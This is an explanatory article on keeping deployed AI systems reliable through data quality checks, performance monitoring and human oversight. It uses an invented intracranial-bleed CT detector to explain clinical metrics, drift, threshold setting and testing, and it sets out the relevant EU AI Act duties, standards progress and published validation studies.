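# Technical reliability and human oversight of deployed AI systems: performance monitoring, data quality and human control

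## What performance monitoring, data quality and human oversight mean

Performance monitoring, data quality control and human oversight are the main ways an organisation keeps a deployed AI system reliable. Data quality control means checking that the data used to train and test the system, and the data it receives in daily use, are correct and suit the task. Performance monitoring means measuring repeatedly after release whether the system still does the task well enough. Human oversight means assigning people to watch the system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight does not happen incidentally, and that somebody must hold the job and have the training and authority to do it.

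Data checks, performance monitoring and human oversight catch different failures. Data checks mostly catch problems before release, such as mislabelled scans or a training set with hardly any elderly patients. They cannot detect changes that happen later, but monitoring can pick up deterioration in service by comparing this month's results with earlier ones. Monitoring produces totals and averages, though, and *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for how hospitals should review AI failures, points out that these rarely explain why a particular failure occurred. A person who checks individual outputs can catch a single wrong one, ideally before it does harm.

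Performance monitoring, data quality control and human oversight developed separately. Manufacturers have long charted a measurement over time, set limits around its normal range and investigated any value outside them. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes proposals to apply this method to AI. Software developers were adopting automated checks by 2008, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Data quality control comes from data management and now has its own international standards for machine learning. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025) is the introductory volume. Human oversight draws on decades of research into how people work with automation in aviation,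 nuclear power and industrial production.

### An invented example and its measures

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to flag bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. This example and its figures are invented. The system processes 10,000 scans a month, of which 500 show bleeding. A flag moves a scan to the front of the queue, and in the basic version of the example, a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

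To score the system, the hospital needs ground truth, the best available record of the correct answer. For a head scan this might be the agreed reading of two senior specialists. Set against ground truth, a month's outputs fall into four groups:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No bleeding | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

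Sensitivity is the share of real positive cases that the system flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of real negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,025 of 9,500, or 95%.

A radiologist looking at a flagged scan needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real positives. Here it is 450 of 925, about 49%. The general formula uses the frequency of bleeding, *p*:

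positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at 5%, that is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), which again comes to about 49%. So roughly half the alerts are false, even though both headline figures are high. There are 19 scans without bleeding for every scan with it, so the 5% of those scans that are wrongly flagged slightly outnumber the 90% of scans with bleeding that are correctly flagged. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because the system gets 94.75% of scans right, while a system that never flagged anything would get 95%.

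The invented figures are close to real ones. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial detectors and found 89.9% sensitivity and 95.1% specificity. It estimated the positive predictive value at roughly 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients, and at up to 89% in high-risk trauma, where more than a third of scans show bleeding.

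A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the hospital collects 200 scans that the system marked as 80% likely to show bleeding, about 160 of them should show it. If only 120 do, the system is overconfident, and a radiologist who relies on the 80% figure will be wrong more often than expected. Sensitivity and specificity can still be high, because they depend only on which scans the system flags.

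The hospital compares all of these numbers with a baseline, which is the performance measured at acceptance. Published figures are a poor substitute for a local baseline. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of a commercial detector on 844 consecutive emergency scans from 2021 at a Danish hospital, with two senior neuroradiologists supplying the ground truth. The figures behind the tool's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were 89.9% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity. In Denmark its sensitivity was similar, at 87.3%, but its specificity was 74%, and only 21.3% of its alerts were correct. In the invented hospital, a specificity of 74% would mean 2,470 false alerts a month where the staff had expected 475.

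A result from one hospital with one scanner is weak evidence about other hospitals, but Alhasan and colleagues also found a gap in pooled data, where commercial detectors lost about 8% of their sensitivity between validation studies and clinical use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) gives the general reason: tests on stored cases may help to establish a baseline, but they were not designed to predict how a system behaves in a changing clinic.

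### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after release in the inputs, in how common the outcomes are, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. The distinction matters because each kind affects different measurements.

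Inputs drift when the system receives a different mix of scans, even though the correct answer for any given scan stays the same. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a case at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. New CT scanners produced larger images with thinner slices, and an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often returned nothing for them. The mix of patients can also change. Most of the false alerts in the Danish study came from harmless features such as thickened membranes and calcium deposits. Calcium deposits become more common with age, so an ageing population could lower specificity even if the software stayed the same.

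When the frequency of an outcome drifts, sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the positive predictive value changes. Suppose a trauma centre opens nearby and takes the worst injuries, so that bleeding in the invented hospital falls from 5% of scans to 3%. The system now finds 270 of 300 bleeds and raises 485 false alerts among 9,700 clear scans. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, drops from 49% to 36%.

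In the third kind, the correct answer for the same scan changes. A new guideline might tell radiologists to record tiny bleeds that they used to ignore. If this adds 60 positives a month and the system flags none of them, sensitivity immediately falls to 450 of 560, or 80%. The frequency of positives also rises, from 5% to 5.6%, which shows that the textbook categories overlap in practice. Dolin and colleagues mention changes in frequency under two of the three headings. The FDA uses the terms even more loosely, treating "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms.

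How often drift does real damage is less clear than a popular statistic suggests. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* that over 90% of AI models can decline over time, and similar claims are common. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces the figure to a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of a model and a dataset from several fields. That result doesn't estimate how many deployed tools will get worse, so decline is a risk to check for rather than a certainty.

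### How the safeguards depend on one another

Some failures can be detected without ground truth, simply by counting how often an algorithm runs. At the Mayo Clinic, one algorithm's weekly count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a series of images, and the routing software no longer recognised it. A wrong output is harder to find because the software still registers the run as successful. Cook and colleagues note that finding such failures requires a person.

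So monitoring needs ground truth, which often comes from reviewers, the people who check individual outputs before or soon after they take effect. In the invented hospital these are the radiologists. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, accepts the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the correct answer. Flanders and colleagues tried this for a bleeding detector on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, using language models to extract from each report whether the radiologist had found bleeding. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed. In 236 of these (14%), the wording was too vague or incomplete to determine whether there was bleeding.

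The radiologists who wrote the reports had access to the detector's output, so their answers were not independent of it. A person may rely too much on an automated system, a tendency known as automation bias, and overlook a bleed because no flag appeared. Suppose this happens with 10 of the 50 bleeds that the invented system misses each month. The reports then list 490 bleeds instead of 500, and the radiologists' mistakes raise the system's measured sensitivity from 90% (450 of 500) to 92% (450 of 490).

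If the hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, it would have no record of the 50 missed bleeds, and a naive calculation would give a sensitivity of 100%. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, raise this problem for systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, because the usual audits of discrepancies would disappear too. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the images the AI system has called normal. The sample would have to be large where misses are rare. In the invented hospital, 500 unflagged scans would contain about three bleeds.

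Re-running the acceptance test every month does not solve the problem either. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers AI "judges", systems that grade the output of other clinical AI systems, and recommends using fixed test cases while also having clinicians review new ones. Fixed cases can show that a judge's behaviour on them has changed, but not whether it is still reliable on current patients. The same reasoning applies to a bleeding detector.

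Reviewers need monitoring results to know when to be suspicious. If the invented system's sensitivity slipped from 90% to 85%, it would miss 25 more bleeds a month. Across a whole department, that is less than one a day, and a single radiologist would probably not notice. An overall average may not help them much, since it can hide a decline in one group of patients, as Dolin and colleagues warn. Commercial detectors find 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 83.5% of those just under the brain's outer membrane, according to Alhasan and colleagues, and a radiologist who knows this can check under the membrane more carefully. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) observes that hospitals commonly leave radiology AI unmonitored, so users must judge for themselves which outputs are reliable.

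Data quality affects both performance monitoring and human oversight. If every scan in the acceptance test came from one modern scanner, the baseline describes performance on that scanner, and the first month's results on an older machine will look like deterioration even though nothing has got worse. Reviewers' corrections can also become training data. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists fix the outlines that some algorithms draw, and the team keeps the corrected versions for developing future models. A reviewer's uncaught error can therefore become a wrong label in the next version's training set.

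### Who does what

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms follow the EU's AI Act, which gives each its own duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the Act's definitions. In the example, a software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. An organisation can be both, as the Mayo Clinic is for the 17 algorithms it built and runs.

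When the provider and the hospital are separate, each has information the other lacks. The provider knows how it trained the system and can repair it, but may see little of what happens in any one hospital. Flanders and colleagues write that some vendors don't monitor local performance and that the rest monitor it incompletely. The hospital has the patients, the reports and the later outcomes, but usually cannot inspect the model. In practice, the hospital therefore has to do much of the measuring and the provider most of the repairing, and neither can do its part well unless they communicate.

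Within the hospital, some people check single cases and others check totals. Gaube and colleagues describe this division for a bleeding detector much like the invented one. A radiologist who sees a wrong output overrides it, setting aside or reversing that output alone. A senior radiologist audits a selection of diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches the aggregate figures for drift. If a pattern emerges, a governance committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the fault to the provider. The hospital then needs a fallback, a procedure for doing the work while the AI system is limited or stopped. Here, the radiologists might go back to reading scans in the order in which doctors marked them urgent.

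These are roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist who overrides five false alerts from the same scanner in one morning is acting as a reviewer. If she also tells the safety officer about the scanner, she is helping to monitor performance, and may have caught a fault weeks before it would show in the monthly figures.

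## What law and technical standards require

The EU's AI Act makes data quality, performance monitoring and human oversight legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or access to essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device in the EU, so the invented bleeding detector would probably qualify this way.

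The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act to postpone them and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU name late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

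Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute has published in full, the rules cover a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. A company that began selling the bleeding detector in 2027 and left its design unchanged could therefore be exempt, unless it intended the detector for public authorities, in which case it would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Medical devices may also face fewer duties, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it will limit for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

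### The provider's duties before release

The European Commission's online edition of the amended Act sets out the main technical duties in Article 9 on risk management and testing, Article 10 on data, Article 12 on logging, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 15 on accuracy and robustness. These duties fall mainly on the provider, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

Under Article 9 the provider must identify, evaluate and address the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat this throughout the system's life using what it learns from monitoring. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Fixing the threshold beforehand stops a provider from choosing one that its system happens to pass. If the bleeding detector reaches 87% sensitivity in its test, a provider that had set the threshold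 at 88% would have to improve the system or narrow its use. Without a prior threshold, the provider could decide that 85% was enough. Article 9 contains no figures, and it is unclear whether the measured value alone must clear the threshold or whether the provider must also allow for chance variation in the test result.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, again without giving a number, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Danish study of a bleeding detector showed that a declared figure may not hold in a particular hospital. For systems that keep learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become part of later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's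 treatment of robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 10 requires the provider to have data management practices that cover where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure, and which gaps and biases they contain. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The words "to the best extent possible" qualify only completeness and freedom from errors, so a provider cannot use them to justify irrelevant or unrepresentative data, although "sufficiently" gives it some room on representativeness. The Commission's summary of the article omits the qualification and calls for data "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force.

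It is harder to know what counts as "possible" under Article 10. The duty to avoid errors extends to labels, which the preamble mentions expressly (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*). Suppose the provider has 100,000 training scans, each labelled by one radiologist, and 2% of the labels are wrong. Two senior specialists could reread every scan and remove most of the 2,000 errors, but this would take 200,000 extra readings. Article 10 sets neither a tolerable error rate nor a limit on cost, so it is unclear whether the provider must do this. Article 9 uses the phrase "technically feasible" for designing out risks, so one could argue that expense is no excuse under either article. A more lenient reading is that the data need only be error-free and complete "in view of the intended purpose", so a wrong label on a small bleed matters but a wrong scanner serial number hardly does. Until regulators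 or courts settle the point, the provider's best protection is probably a record of the error rate it found, what it did about it and why it stopped there.

Checking for bias can require data on ethnicity, health or other matters that data protection law specially protects. The new Article 4a, which already applies, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Article 4a also covers deployers and other AI systems, which the Act's earlier provision did not. The invented hospital could use it to check whether the detector misses more bleeds in one ethnic group, although the extension to deployers does not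 require the hospital to do so.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results. The provider of a bleeding detector therefore has to work out what its logs should contain. If the logs omit the software version, for example, the hospital will struggle to tell whether a fall in sensitivity began with an update.

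### Human oversight under Article 14

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) then lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
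- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override an output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm.

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", which can be read in two ways. The phrase may affect only how fully the provider supports each ability. A stop control for the bleeding detector, for instance, could be a setting that turns off its flags and restores the ordinary queue. A provider might instead claim that the phrase lets it leave out an ability altogether, perhaps by supplying nothing to help a radiologist interpret a flag. Article 14(3) provides some criteria for judging that claim, because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The basic duty in Article 14(1) is also not qualified by proportionality. If radiologists had too little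 information to recognise a wrong flag, the provider would be in breach on either reading. In less extreme cases, the provider decides first, and an assessment body or a regulator may later disagree.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The protection depends on how independent their checks are. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of false matches will get past both. If one checker copies the other's verdict, the figure stays at 10%. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent, but Article 14 does not expressly forbid showing one checker the other's answer.

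The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### Duties once the system is in use

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The amendment left these duties unchanged but weakened the general duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. A hospital could satisfy Article 4 with a general course and still breach Article 26 if the radiologists overseeing the detector lacked the necessary competence.

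The deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. In the invented hospital, this would cover choosing which scans to send to the detector. The deployer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it.

The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The definition of a serious incident given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to health. A missed bleed could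 qualify if it left the scan waiting too long in the queue.

The provider has its own monitoring duty. *Article 72*, in Springlex's copy of the original Act, requires it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and evaluate whether the system still complies. The data "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither provision clearly obliges a hospital to send the provider its confirmed diagnoses, without which the provider cannot calculate sensitivity. The two organisations would benefit from settling this in their contract.

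Article 72 also requires a written monitoring plan. The Act's original wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a binding template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template.

The amendment postponed the chapter containing Articles 9 to 15 and 26, but not the chapter containing Article 72 on post-market monitoring. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert therefore dates the monitoring duty for many regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2026. The earlier date probably has little practical effect so far, because the classification rules and the requirements that providers would monitor against do not yet apply.

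### Harmonised standards and their progress

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave much of the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a presumption of conformity, which means regulators presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can still show otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method must itself show that the method is good enough.

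Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, is known to have reached that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The standard covers the provider's organisation, including its procedures and responsibilities. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, links the intended presumption to Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. A provider that follows the standard therefore gains no presumption that its training data or human oversight arrangements are adequate.

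The standards for those tasks were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Related article | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Under development, July 2026 |
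| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, ISO/IEC 24970 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3, ISO/IEC 42105 | Under development, July 2026 |

The ISO/IEC documents are international standards, and publication alone would not give them legal effect under the AI Act. The same is true of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, which is already available.

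In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even a draft finished on time would need the Commission's review.

Teresa Anjinho, who as European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the drafting of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her criticism has some merit because the drafts will, in practice, help decide how many data errors the law tolerates and how much human checking it requires.

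### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware of" automation bias, but it does not expressly require anyone to reduce the bias. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have complied, even if radiologists kept missing bleeds the detector had not flagged. A radiologist with two minutes per scan may understand automation bias and still have no time to resist it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a similar criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), arguing that the Act's focus on providers deals poorly with the causes of automation bias in a system's design and context of use. They also question whether an awareness requirement is enforceable.

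The usual reply is that a law covering recruitment software, border control and medical devices cannot prescribe the details, so standards and deployers must supply them. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias. The Act also gives regulators some basis for demanding more than a warning. Overreliance is a foreseeable risk, so the provider should address it under Article 9. Article 26 requires the deployer to give its overseers "the necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time.

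The division of labour in this reply is sound, but it currently depends on a human oversight standard that was still a draft in July. It also needs a way to test whether oversight works, because neither a provider nor a regulator can judge that by reading a manual.

### Data protection law and US federal rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights in place.

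Article 22 is narrower than Article 14 because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 14 also covers systems that only advise. Article 22 would probably not apply to the invented hospital, where a radiologist reads every scan. But an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

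In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them for declining performance and harmful effects, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Because the rules apply only to federal agencies, they would cover bleeding-detection software used in a federal veterans' hospital but not in a private hospital.

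## Setting performance requirements and testing before release

Because the AI Act sets no accuracy figure, a hospital that wants a bleeding detector must decide how good the detector needs to be. A sensible procedure is to state the intended use, list the possible errors and their consequences, choose measures, set the pass marks and subgroups, test on local scans, run the system silently alongside current practice, and then decide on release. Setting the pass marks before testing prevents anyone from fitting them to the results, and Article 9 of the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to do the same.

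### Intended use and the cost of errors

A statement of intended use specifies the patients, the inputs, the output and what people will do with the output. The hypothetical hospital might limit the detector to the first head scan of adults from the emergency department, and use its flags only to reorder scans that a radiologist will read anyway. Both the test and the permitted use would then exclude children and follow-up scans after surgery.

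The statement also determines how an error affects patients. A scan with a missed bleed waits its ordinary turn, while a false alert moves a clear scan up the queue and makes other patients wait longer. If the hospital later stopped reading unflagged scans, a patient with a missed bleed could be sent home, and the original test would no longer justify using the detector in this way.

The hospital can ask its clinicians how many false alerts they would accept to have one more bleed read early, instead of putting a monetary value on each kind of error. If they settle on nine, a missed bleed counts as much as nine false alerts.

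### Choosing measures and a decision threshold

Accuracy counts every error the same, which is why the invented system scores slightly below one that never raises an alert. Weighting the errors by cost reverses the ranking:

| | Misses | False alerts | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented system | 50 | 475 | 94.75% | 925 |
| Never flags | 500 | 0 | 95% | 4,500 |
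| Flags every scan | 0 | 9,500 | 5% | 9,500 |

Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the real example of a cleared detector of blood clots in the lung with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such clots, its accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alerts are false. They recommend replacing accuracy with measures such as the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and ignores the thousands of easy clot-free scans that inflate accuracy. However, F1 weights misses and false alerts equally, so it doesn't suit a hospital that considers one nine times worse than the other.

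Net benefit accounts for false alerts by subtracting them from the number of bleeds found, at the agreed exchange rate of nine false alerts to one bleed. Here that gives 450 − 475/9, or about 397 bleeds per 10,000 scans. Flagging no scans scores zero, and flagging every scan scores −556. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes comparing a model with these two trivial policies as a basic sanity check, since a model that does worse than either is not worth using.

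*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures and recommends reporting net benefit along with a calibration plot, the spread of predicted probabilities for each outcome, and the AUROC. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It helps in comparing models but gives little information about how a system performs at the decision threshold people will use. In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a 2026 test on 1,419 head scans, the software had an AUROC of 0.93 for strokes caused by blocked blood flow but found only 59.2% of them.

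That setting is the decision threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. It follows from the costs. Suppose the system gives a scan a probability *p* of showing bleeding. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alert. Flagging the scan has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the alert is wasted if the scan is clear. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

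*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With *M* nine times *F*, the threshold is 1/10, so the system should flag any scan with more than a 10% chance of bleeding. On average, flagging ten scans at 10% would catch one bleed and raise nine false alerts, the most the clinicians said they would accept. If unflagged scans went unread and a miss were as bad as 99 false alerts, the threshold would fall to 1%.

A common alternative, the Youden index, picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Klontzas and colleagues advise against using it uncritically because weighting the two equally rarely makes clinical sense. Where 5% of scans show bleeding, maximising the sum implicitly treats one missed bleed as being as bad as 19 false alerts, even if clinicians disagree.

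Some products have a fixed threshold, so the hospital can only check whether that threshold gives enough net benefit at the hospital's own exchange rate, or ask the provider to change it.

### Pass marks and sample size

Before testing, the hospital writes down its pass marks and the subgroups it will examine separately. Measured values vary by chance, so the pass marks should account for this. For example, the hospital might require the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, to lie entirely above 85%.

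The number of bleeds needed to estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* is

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For 90% sensitivity to within 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 bleeds. Since 5% of scans show bleeding, the hospital needs 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 consecutive scans, a little over three weeks' work. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give equivalent formulas for specificity and predictive values.

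In a test with 385 bleeds, the detector passes if it finds at least 340. A detector with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 88% of such tests, and one with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about 4%. Raising the pass mark to 87% would make the 90% detector fail about half the time, so a hospital that wants a stricter mark needs a larger test.

Measuring sensitivity in a subgroup takes far more data. Suppose an older scanner handles a tenth of the patients and bleeding is equally common among them. The 7,700 scans include 770 from that machine, with only 38 or 39 bleeds, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 9.5. A detector that found 90% of those bleeds could have a true sensitivity of little more than 80%. Getting the margin back to 3 points would take 77,000 consecutive scans, nearly eight months' worth.

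A quicker way is to search the archive for 385 bleeds from the older scanner. That measures sensitivity, but not positive predictive value, because the hospital has chosen the mix of cases. It may also overstate sensitivity, since the search will find only the bleeds that radiologists reported.

Whittle and colleagues suggest a margin of 5 points or less. At 5 points, the main test would shrink to 139 bleeds and 2,780 scans. They add that sample sizes for sensitivity and similar measures should supplement those for calibration, which usually needs the most data. Local tests can be much smaller. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a 2025 study of a Swedish hospital, a radiologist describes reviewing "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before introducing a system. In the invented hospital, 100 scans would contain about five bleeds,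 and even 1,000 scans would leave a margin of more than 8 points.

Establishing ground truth is the most laborious part of testing. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) reduced this work in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*. They had 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital, each already read by two radiologists and then by three AI systems. They re-examined only the tenth of scans on which at least one of the five readers had reported or suspected bleeding, and counted the rest as clear. This method misses any bleed that all five missed, so it slightly overstates their sensitivity. Rereading a random sample of the scans that all five considered clear would help show by how much. Errors in the test labels can also distort the result.

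### When published results do not carry over

The best-known example of the risk of skipping local tests is a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software. Every 15 minutes, the model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, but only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

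The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Developing the model on 405,000 patient encounters did not correct the problem with Epic's definition.

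Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This would reduce false alerts, but it could not recover any of the missed patients and would leave the AUROC unchanged. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of this first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so Michigan's result was not universal.

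Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. It outperformed its predecessor at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, which may explain part of the difference. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss many more patients.

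The same study shows why the definition of a system's intended use should cover when the system gives no answer. Epic advised against relying on scores from a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a system that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

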